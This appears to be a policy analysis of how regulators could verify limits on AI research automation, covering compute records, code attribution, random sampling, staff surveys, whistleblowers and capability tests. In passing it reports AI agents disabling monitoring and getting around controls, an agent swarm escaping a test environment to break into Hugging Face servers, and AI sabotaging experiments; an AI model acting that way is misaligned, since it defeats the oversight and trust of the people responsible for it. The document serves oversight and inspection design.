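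The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would add a federal version of the state duties. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, its rules on internal models would require companies to explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send confidential summaries to the Department of Commerce, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

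In proposals from the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues found that no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of the information they wanted about automated AI research. Their plan would let companies choose whether to publish the extent of their automation, so a regulator who suspected a company of exceeding a limit would have to prove it using records the company had no duty to create.

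## Company records of code, agent work, compute and spending

A law that makes AI companies keep records has to specify which records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics of how far automation has gone and whether people still oversee the work. Five depend on experiments with models, such as benchmark tests, and two on staff surveys. The other seven come from records. One of these counts defects in AI-generated work, and another counts incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The remaining five describe how a company uses its people, chips and money, so they bear most directly on how much of the work AI does.

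The table lists these five. "Compute" is processing power, mostly from AI chips, and "internal inference" is running trained models for the company's own work. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' view of how much a company or its staff could lose if the figures leaked.

| Record | How to calculate it | What could move it apart from automation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Software classifies the activity on each researcher's screen; the company reports the mean and median share of time per activity | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
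| Research headcount | Count researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product and business staff | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy | Moderate to high |
| Split of compute | Divide all computation among training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and service to customers | Efficiency gains, customer demand, pressure from investors | High |
| Compute share of research spending | Divide compute costs for R&D by all R&D costs | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste | Moderate |
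| Permission list | List what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs | A rewritten policy with no change in practice | Moderate to high |

### People and their time

If AI is taking over research, researchers should spend less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing agents and reading what they produce. If a team's time on coding fell from 40% to 10% in a year, while its time on directing and reviewing AI rose from 5% to 40%, that would be strong evidence of automation. Benchmarks can't provide this evidence, because a model that passes a test may still get little use at the company. But software that monitors researchers' screens can't record an idea someone has on a walk, or tell whether someone is reading a page carefully or just staring at it. Staff may also object to being monitored this way.

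To judge how thorough review is, an inspector needs to know how much there is to review as well as how long people spend on it. Ten hours a week could be thorough or superficial, depending on how much the agents wrote. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees have turned to building tools that monitor the agents.

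Headcount is easier to collect, since personnel departments already have it and many researchers list their employer on LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues warn that automation may not shrink the research staff. Until AI can do the whole job, it can make the remaining human work more valuable, and a company may hire more people to do it. Automation did affect the kind of people Anthropic sought. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical openings. An inspector might therefore learn more from the breakdown by seniority than from the total.

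Chan and colleagues also propose recording how widely researchers' performance varies, because powerful tools could widen the gap between people who use them well and people who don't. They suggest measuring performance by salary, code contributions or the size of a researcher's compute budget, among other things. These are poor measures of research, because a breakthrough can follow a long unproductive period, and I expect most disputes about this record to be about which measures to use.

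### Chips and money

In compute records, inspectors should compare internal inference with inference for customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal inference doubles while customers' use stays flat, the company is using its own models much more. Companies already track their compute closely, because they have to reserve hardware for a large training run months ahead, but they don't all classify it in the same way. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The chips spend much of such a run on inference, so a company could reasonably record that time as either training or inference.

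This is the only one of the five records that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive. It would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first stage of training.

The compute share of research spending gives less away. The formula is

compute share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100.

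As AI takes over work that people used to do, compute's share of spending should rise and the share spent on salaries should fall. But compute's share can also rise or fall for other reasons. For example, an invented company spends $600 million a year on compute for research, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else. Inference for its agents accounts for $50 million of the compute spending. The table shows three possible second years for this company.

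| | Compute ($m) | Staff ($m) | Other ($m) | Compute share | Agent inference as a share of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60% | 17% |
| Spends $400m more on agents | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 71% | 150% |
| Spends $400m more on a training run | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 71% | 17% |
| Uses the extra agents, but compute costs half as much | 500 | 300 | 100 | 56% | 75% |

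Compute's share of spending rises to 71% whether the company buys agents' work or a bigger training run. If the price of compute halves, the share drops below its starting point even though the agents do far more. The right-hand column separates the agents from the training run, so an inspector would want both the spending share and the split of compute. The figure in that column still halves when the price does, but a count of operations or chip-hours does not.

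OpenAI already calculates something close to the right-hand column. In November 2026, the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compared its agents' use with the cost of human labour. It also covered researchers' time, lines of code and numbers of experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers were running up as much as $23,000 a day in compute for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would be $5.75 million for one person. A company that runs its own models on its own chips could price this work at its own costs or at what customers pay, so a rule based on dollars would have to specify which.

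### What AI may do without asking

A permission list is the natural record for checking a rule that requires a human decision at named steps. For actions such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, the company lists the normal level of approval and any important exceptions. Companies that use agents have to set these permissions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. A detailed list could help an attacker find weak points, but a summary such as "AI systems cannot change production code on their own" is much safer to share.

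The list describes policy, and practice may differ. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, and agents may get around the controls. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to disable monitoring. An inspector should therefore compare the list with the logs. If starting a large run requires approval, each large run in the logs should have an approval for that run dated before it started.

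Pistillo and colleagues would add to the list the amount of compute that agents may use on experiments at their own discretion. This would be useful because a company could describe an agent as "supervised" even if it chooses its own experiments and can use 100,000 chip-hours on them without approval.

### What the companies have published

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how much AI R&D was automated, how well people oversaw agents, and how the company allocated compute. Anthropic expected the numbers to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. Other published figures cover code and agents' working hours, and what they mean depends partly on how each company counted.

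In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is also a conservative estimate, because the attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude's share of merged code was above 90% by November.

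How a company counts code generated by ordinary software can by itself change AI's measured share substantially. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines, of which AI wrote 80,000, ordinary software generated 12,000 and people typed 8,000. AI's share is 80% of all the lines but 91% of those written by AI or people. Anthropic's choices lower its figure, which is sensible caution in a company describing how fast it is changing. Under a legal ceiling on AI's share, the same gaps in attribution would help a company stay below the limit.

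Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Elsewhere, the same article uses 2021–2025 as the base period, which includes a year when output was already climbing. An inspector would need to choose a single base period.

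Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed the code was as good and as concise as before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. Under every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

The share of Anthropic's R&D work at each automation level can still change substantially. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude's share of merged code was already above 80% in May, so it could rise by less than 20 points however much the work changed. But automation levels are subjective ratings, whereas an inspector can count lines of code.

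OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in September, and 5.7 in November. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the figure measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours, not what they discover. An agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays, so a ratio of 5.7 is about what OpenAI would get if every researcher kept two agents running day and night.

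The hours of agent work a company records also depend on whether it counts time spent waiting. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. If another company measured sessions from start to finish, ten recorded hours might include only two hours of activity.

A single large project can dominate such a ratio. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI resolved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or 110,000 agent workdays. A staff of 1,000 would need 110 working days to match it. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that measures such as AI's share of code, the volume of code and agent workdays have reached their ceiling or soon will.

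### Share of work and speed

In September, the first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI does not treat these figures as measures of overall progress, which it expected to lag behind them because research has many other bottlenecks.

AI can speed up part of a project far more than it speeds up the whole. Suppose a project would take ten months, and AI does half of the work ten times as fast. That half shrinks from five months to half a month, but the other half still takes five months. The project now takes 5.5 months, an overall speedup of only about 1.8 times.

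AI's measured share of tasks can keep rising with little further effect on progress. Suppose AI and people each complete 50 tasks a month. If AI becomes ten times faster and the company has it complete 500, while people still complete 50, AI's share rises from 50% to 91%. But progress may hardly change if most of the extra tasks are minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and miss a large jump in speed. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, AI did 90% of the work and the whole went 5.3 times faster. If AI then took over the last 10%, also at ten times the speed, the whole would go ten times faster than without AI. The speed would nearly double, but AI's share of the work would rise by only ten points. Chan and colleagues warn that one task only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, might hold back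 everything else, and that automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

Experts disagree about how much more productive staff must become for the pace of overall progress to double. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to boost productivity by roughly ten times more than the company had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times. Redwood was very sceptical of that figure and guessed that about five times would be enough.

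A modest difference in assumptions can produce a gap this large. In the formula for Amdahl's law, a 40-fold speed-up of labour doubles progress if labour accounts for 51% of the original process. A fivefold speed-up does so if labour accounts for 62.5%. Both sides use more complicated reasoning than this formula, but it shows how sensitive the answer is to labour's assumed share. A company and an inspector could therefore agree on every record and still disagree by a factor of eight about how much labour must speed up to double the pace of progress.

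This is a good reason to set limits on things that records measure directly, such as approvals or chip-hours, unless the rule has to be about speed.

### Checking the records

Chan and colleagues point out that companies would collect most of these figures themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Today's published figures come from companies that face no limit on automation. Once a limit applied, inspectors would need ways to check the figures.

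**Labels on AI-written code** would let an inspector recalculate AI's share of the code from the code history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for such labels. They would be least reliable where people and AI wrote a passage together, or where somebody copied code from a chat window and saved it as their own. An inspector could search the agents' logs for samples of the unlabelled code. A match would show that a label was missing, and many matches would suggest that the company's total for AI-written code was too low.

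**Chip and cloud bills** provide a check that doesn't depend on the research teams. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic, in its September measurements, called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. Suppose a company rents 50,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 36 million chip-hours. It declares 18 million for training, 9 million for experiments, 6 million for customers and 1 million for internal inference, which leaves 2 million unexplained. Some of the chips may have been broken or idle. But the gap, though under 6% of the total, is twice the declared internal inference, so the company's agents could have done three times as much work as it admitted.

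A computing bill is most useful to inspectors when it comes from a separate business with no stake in what they find, but AI companies often lack such a supplier. Google runs its own data centres, so its AI researchers get most of their computing from their own employer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing services, and Microsoft does both with OpenAI. Electricity records would help inspectors check total computing use, but they can't show whether a chip was training a model or running an agent.

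Records of compute and staff can also help explain a change in how fast a company's models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR examined Anthropic's data on both. METR became confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main alternatives to automation as a cause, did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster.

**Random samples** are necessary because there is far too much to read. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. After further automated filtering, people choose about 50 of the flagged transcripts to review. This process is designed to find the worst behaviour, so an inspector can't use those 50 to estimate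 how common breaches are among the rest.

If 1% of the records show a breach, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 records this is about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 records test a set of 50 million about as well as a set of 50,000.

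For rarer breaches, the inspector can divide three by the breach rate to get the approximate number of records needed. A breach in one record per thousand requires about 3,000 records, and one per million requires about 3 million. Finding no breaches in a sample of 300 therefore doesn't show that a company has obeyed the rule. If 250,000 of 50 million transcripts (0.5%) contained a breach, a sample of 300 would still include none of them about 22% of the time.

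Sampling therefore works well for checking widespread practices, such as agents routinely changing production code without review, but poorly for finding a single forbidden training run. If a company approved 400 large runs in a year and one approval was false, a sample of 300 would miss it a quarter of the time, so the inspector should check all 400.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every breach in the sample. A reader who misses half of them needs about 600 records instead of 300. An inspector could plant some known breaches in the sample to find out what share a reader misses. Pistillo and colleagues want similar tests of companies' own reviewers. They cite American airports, where officials project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice.

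The hardest condition to meet is that the records must be complete. If a company runs its forbidden work on a platform that keeps no logs, an inspector could read every record it hands over and find nothing. She can reduce this problem by picking 300 chip-hours at random from the cloud provider's invoices and asking the company for the record of what each chip was doing. If 1% of the chip-hours have no record, she has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Financial auditors do the same when they start from a supplier's invoice and look for the matching entry in a company's accounts. This method can't find chips that don't appear on any bill.

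### What a duty to keep records would have to cover

For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of measures including the split of compute and the spending share, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets and help officials follow the trend, but they couldn't be used to enforce a limit because they wouldn't show which company had exceeded it.

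To enforce a limit, a government would need companies to keep the underlying records as well as the summaries. The records would include the log of every job on the company's chips, agents' transcripts, code history with its labels, and dated copies of each permission list. Without dated copies, a company could loosen its rules in March, tighten them before an inspection in June and hand over only the June version. The company could send the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. The inspector could then detect later tampering, but not events the company never logged.

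Storage costs should not be a serious objection. If a company produced 100 million one-megabyte transcripts a week, a year's worth would fill 5,200 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost about $104,000 a month, less than five days of the largest coding-agent bills that Udinmwen reported. Keeping the transcripts secure would cost more, since they would contain much of the company's research.

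The duty should also specify how often companies report. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics describe automation that has already happened. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that rate, a quarterly figure could be 12 points out of date just before the next one arrived. Companies could report totals of chip-hours or agent time monthly or even daily, because computers already produce them. Ratings of automation level take human judgment, so companies would have to report them less often.

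Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That could provide much better checks than published totals. But a company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it. During METR's 2026 assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also meant to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped midway.

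## Surveys, interviews, sworn statements and whistleblowers

An approval log can show that a manager signed off on a training run, but not whether she read the proposal first. People who work at an AI company know many things its logs don't record, such as which rules everybody ignores. Asking them usually takes little time or money, but they may misjudge how much AI does for them, or have reasons not to disclose it.

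### Staff surveys

Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI tools save them on each kind of task, and how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Such surveys are easy to run and reveal few secrets. But researchers may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it later because they have come to expect more. They may also leave out work that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

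Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used this conclusion as its main reason for arguing that there was a very low risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 was already scoring near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out.

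The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

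The May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had counted one of the five people as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question. METR raised this in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake.

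The answer options were a bigger problem, because somebody who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as somebody who put it at 49%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that Claude could replace a junior colleague within three months, Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that this was unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

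The sample of 16 was also small. If 17% of a large research staff thought the model did meet the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. So even a unanimous answer can't rule out that about one researcher in six disagrees.

METR thought the survey's framing might have encouraged employees to give reassuring answers. Employees read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher tier in its safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

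Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even without pressure, this method biases the results, because it corrects answers that overstate the model's capabilities and not those that understate them. An inspector should follow up with everyone or with a random sample.

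More fundamentally, METR doubted whether employees can answer such questions at all, since its own trial had shown that developers misjudge how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress might become dramatically faster even if people still chose the direction while AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An inspector deciding whether a company has met a burden of proof should likewise separate the question of whether the claim is true from whether the company has shown it.

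There is much less outside evidence about a model that a company keeps to itself. METR's review, delivered to Anthropic on 27 April, did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company already had but had not released to the public.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes its tests of the model, reported that staff were getting about four times as much done. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with its own experience, but published almost nothing about the survey behind the figure. Redwood Research objected that a "productivity gain" can mean several things:

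| Meaning | The question an inspector would ask |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | If nobody had AI, how many times faster would everyone have to work for the company to be equally productive? |
| More staff | If nobody had AI, how many times more people of similar skill would the company need? |
| Time saved on current work | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| AI's share | What fraction of the work did AI do? |

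One person's answers to these questions can differ widely. Suppose a researcher uses AI to produce ten analyses in a 40-hour week, and each would have taken her 16 hours by hand. All ten would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she worked four times as fast. But if only three of the analyses were worth having, those would have taken her 48 hours by hand, so AI made her only about 1.2 times as productive.

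Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff work four times faster. Its own guess, which it held with low confidence, was about 1.55 times. It then estimated what such gains would do to the pace of AI progress. In its model, if staff work *X* times faster and the chips available for experiments stay the same, research goes *X*<sup>0.55</sup> times faster. Redwood credits research with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest, so

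overall speed-up = (2/3) × *X*<sup>0.55</sup> + 1/3.

A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times faster, and a gain of 1.55 about 1.2 times faster. Redwood is unsure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times faster.

Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic acceleration. If a government set its limit at a doubling, an inspector who heard only that staff were "four times as productive" could not tell whether the company was well below the limit or already above it. If Redwood had accepted the strongest reading of the fourfold figure, it would have cut its median forecast for AI reaching parity in AI research from five years to about two and a half.

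Redwood wants companies to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent on it, and prefers that a third party run the surveys. It would also rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the definitions than from a representative sample, whereas METR wants a larger sample. METR's preference is safer for an inspector, because a company could choose which of its experts to put forward. The inspector could draw a random sample and explain the definitions before asking any questions.

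Under a legal limit, employees would also know that a high answer might stop their own projects. Chan and colleagues already suspect that researchers, to protect their reputations, would understate AI's part in important decisions. They propose attaching a short questionnaire to the approval of each large training run. It would ask whether AI generated the options, analysed the data, or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. People could still lie on the form, but an inspector could question them later about a specific answer.

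### Interviews under a right of access

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and counts interviews among the easiest to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they inspect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide do work that advances frontier AI, so inspectors could interview a large share of them.

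If the rule requires human approval, an inspector could pick one training run from the logs and separately question the manager who approved it, the engineer who launched it and whoever allocated the chips. A manager who actually made the decision should be able to say what she considered rejecting and why. People who are covering up would have to give matching answers to questions they couldn't predict. Separate questioning works well against a careless company, but less well against one that has rehearsed its staff or made sure those who meet inspectors know nothing.

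Who else is in the room can also affect what people say in an interview, as UN inspectors found in Baghdad. An engineer might say little in front of a company lawyer, though she may well need a lawyer of her own. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct. That would protect the researcher from being bullied by inspectors, but she could hardly speak freely if her own government were running the forbidden project.

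Polygraphs are unlikely to help much. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all personnel, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. That seems right as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof, since most people who fail a weak test may be honest, like most of the flagged firms in the earlier example.

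### Signed statements

Scher also proposes that high-risk companies regularly submit statements, signed by employees in different divisions (perhaps five or more), that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The statements cost almost nothing and make cheating harder, because the company must either persuade more people to lie or hide the work from them.

Scher expects a highly competent violator to get past this check. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a forbidden project. If an inspector picks five signatories at random, the chance that any of them knows is only about 10%. The inspector would need about 140 signatories for a 95% chance. If 200 employees knew, five signatories would include at least one of them 67% of the time. A company that picked the signatories itself could avoid everyone who knew. An inspector would therefore do better to choose them, starting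 with people who could hardly miss a hidden project, such as those who allocate chips.

The wording of a sworn statement also matters, because people can honestly swear only to what they know. A manager can swear that she read the proposals for 12 listed training runs and decided on each one herself, but hardly anyone at a large company knows enough to swear that no AI system leads any research there.

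The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their companies' financial reports each quarter, and they face criminal penalties for false statements. An AI law could require executives to certify figures on chip use and human approvals in the same way. This would cost the government little, because an executive who might go to prison has a strong reason to find out what is happening and to demand written assurances from the managers below them.

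However, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive knew the statement was false, and some executives would deliberately avoid finding out. Certification also works better for financial reports, because companies share accounting rules and outside auditors check the books. No such rules exist for measuring the share of research that AI does, so two honest executives could certify very different figures for the same work. The threat of prison would also do little to deter an executive whose government ordered the violation.

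### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can tell an inspector things the inspector would not have known to ask about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the company from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that slower testing would have delayed the models' release. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the group's leader in August.

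Scher ranks whistleblowing among the most useful mechanisms, partly because tips can expose projects that inspectors don't know exist. Whistleblowers need a secure channel outside the company that accepts anonymous reports. Even an anonymous report can help the company identify its source, because if it describes a meeting of six people, there are only six suspects. A regulator can protect the source by asking for the same facts in a routine request for records. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers whose governments might punish them, and to their families.

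Paying whistleblowers may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who make false accusations earn nothing, because the payment depends on a successful case.

This model doesn't fit the present AI laws well. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $300,000. A researcher at a frontier company might lose far more than that in salary and shares. The securities regulator's programme would pay nothing on a $1 million penalty, because it covers only sanctions above that amount. If a regulator ordered a company to stop a project but did not fine it, the whistleblower would get no reward. A government that wanted to attract tips about automation would need much larger fines, or a reward fund that did not depend on them.

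Whistleblowers also need protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which holds the personnel files and must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

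SB 53's protection is narrow. Most engineers' jobs don't involve assessing safety risks, so they have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't include independent evaluators among the people an employee may tell. And since no state limits automation, an employee who reported only that AI was now doing most of the research would be reporting something legal.

Automation will also reduce the number of people who could report a violation, so inspectors can expect the fewest tips from the companies that have automated the most. Suppose each person on a forbidden project has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people on the project, there is a 92% chance that somebody reports it. If agents replace all but five of them, the chance falls to 23%.

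### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

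The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation. He said separately that OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

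The other two, Balesni and Wang, described different circumstances. Balesni said he had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said she had once needed access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

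Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal added details, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarised. OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the firings. Constantin says Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood, and notes that the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

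It is hard to judge between these accounts because OpenAI's public statement did not describe what the researchers did or what information was involved. The company has a real interest in controlling its secrets, and a rule that staff must use approved channels is not unreasonable. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could have settled the matter, including in the researchers' favour. But OpenAI had brought METR in, and Korbak's job was to talk to it. Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, an employee with a similar job can't learn from its statement which conversations would get her fired, so her safest response is to say less.

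The House Democrats' letter of 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. It also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and set a deadline of 13 November. The researchers urged OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

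A written company policy would help, but the company could change it. An inspection law could instead give every employee the right to disclose confidential information to named inspectors, through a channel that keeps a record and that the company can't read. If the company dismissed someone who had used the channel, it would have to prove that its reason was unrelated.

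## Capability tests and controlled experiments

An inspector who doubts a company's records and the word of its staff can test its models. A capability test scores a model on a set of tasks to show whether it can do that kind of work, but it doesn't show whether the company uses the model for that work. A low score can also mislead, because a model that fails the tests when working alone might still do most of a company's research if engineers correct it every few minutes.

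Tests would be most useful for clearing companies of suspicion. If none of a company's models could plan a research project, inspectors wouldn't need to search its logs for signs that one was doing so. But it is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't.

### Tests of AI research skill

Chan and colleagues list four public tests. In SWE-bench, a model fixes reported bugs in real open-source software. In MLE-bench, it enters past machine-learning competitions, and in PaperBench it tries to reproduce published research. In RE-Bench, it works on open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. Nearly all of this work is engineering, and few tests cover coming up with research ideas or choosing between them. In one early experiment, though, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes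 beat human experts.

A high score can overstate a model's skill. The tasks often come from public websites and papers, so the model may have seen the answers in training. Automatic scoring also accepts work that people would reject. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's checks.

Anthropic has an internal test in which a model must make AI training code run faster. Its models achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was developing AI 52 times faster, because engineers have probably already removed the obvious waste from the code for the largest training runs. Faster code also speeds up only part of the research, and the remaining parts limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

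In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its task-based tests were becoming less able to measure improvement. Once a model completes nearly every task, a much better one gets almost the same score. An inspector who relied on such tests would see scores level off just as the models became able to do most of the work.

Newer tests try to measure judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,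 2026) reported that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Results like these somewhat support a company's claim that people still choose its experiments. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, and a company can let a model make decisions even if the model makes them badly.

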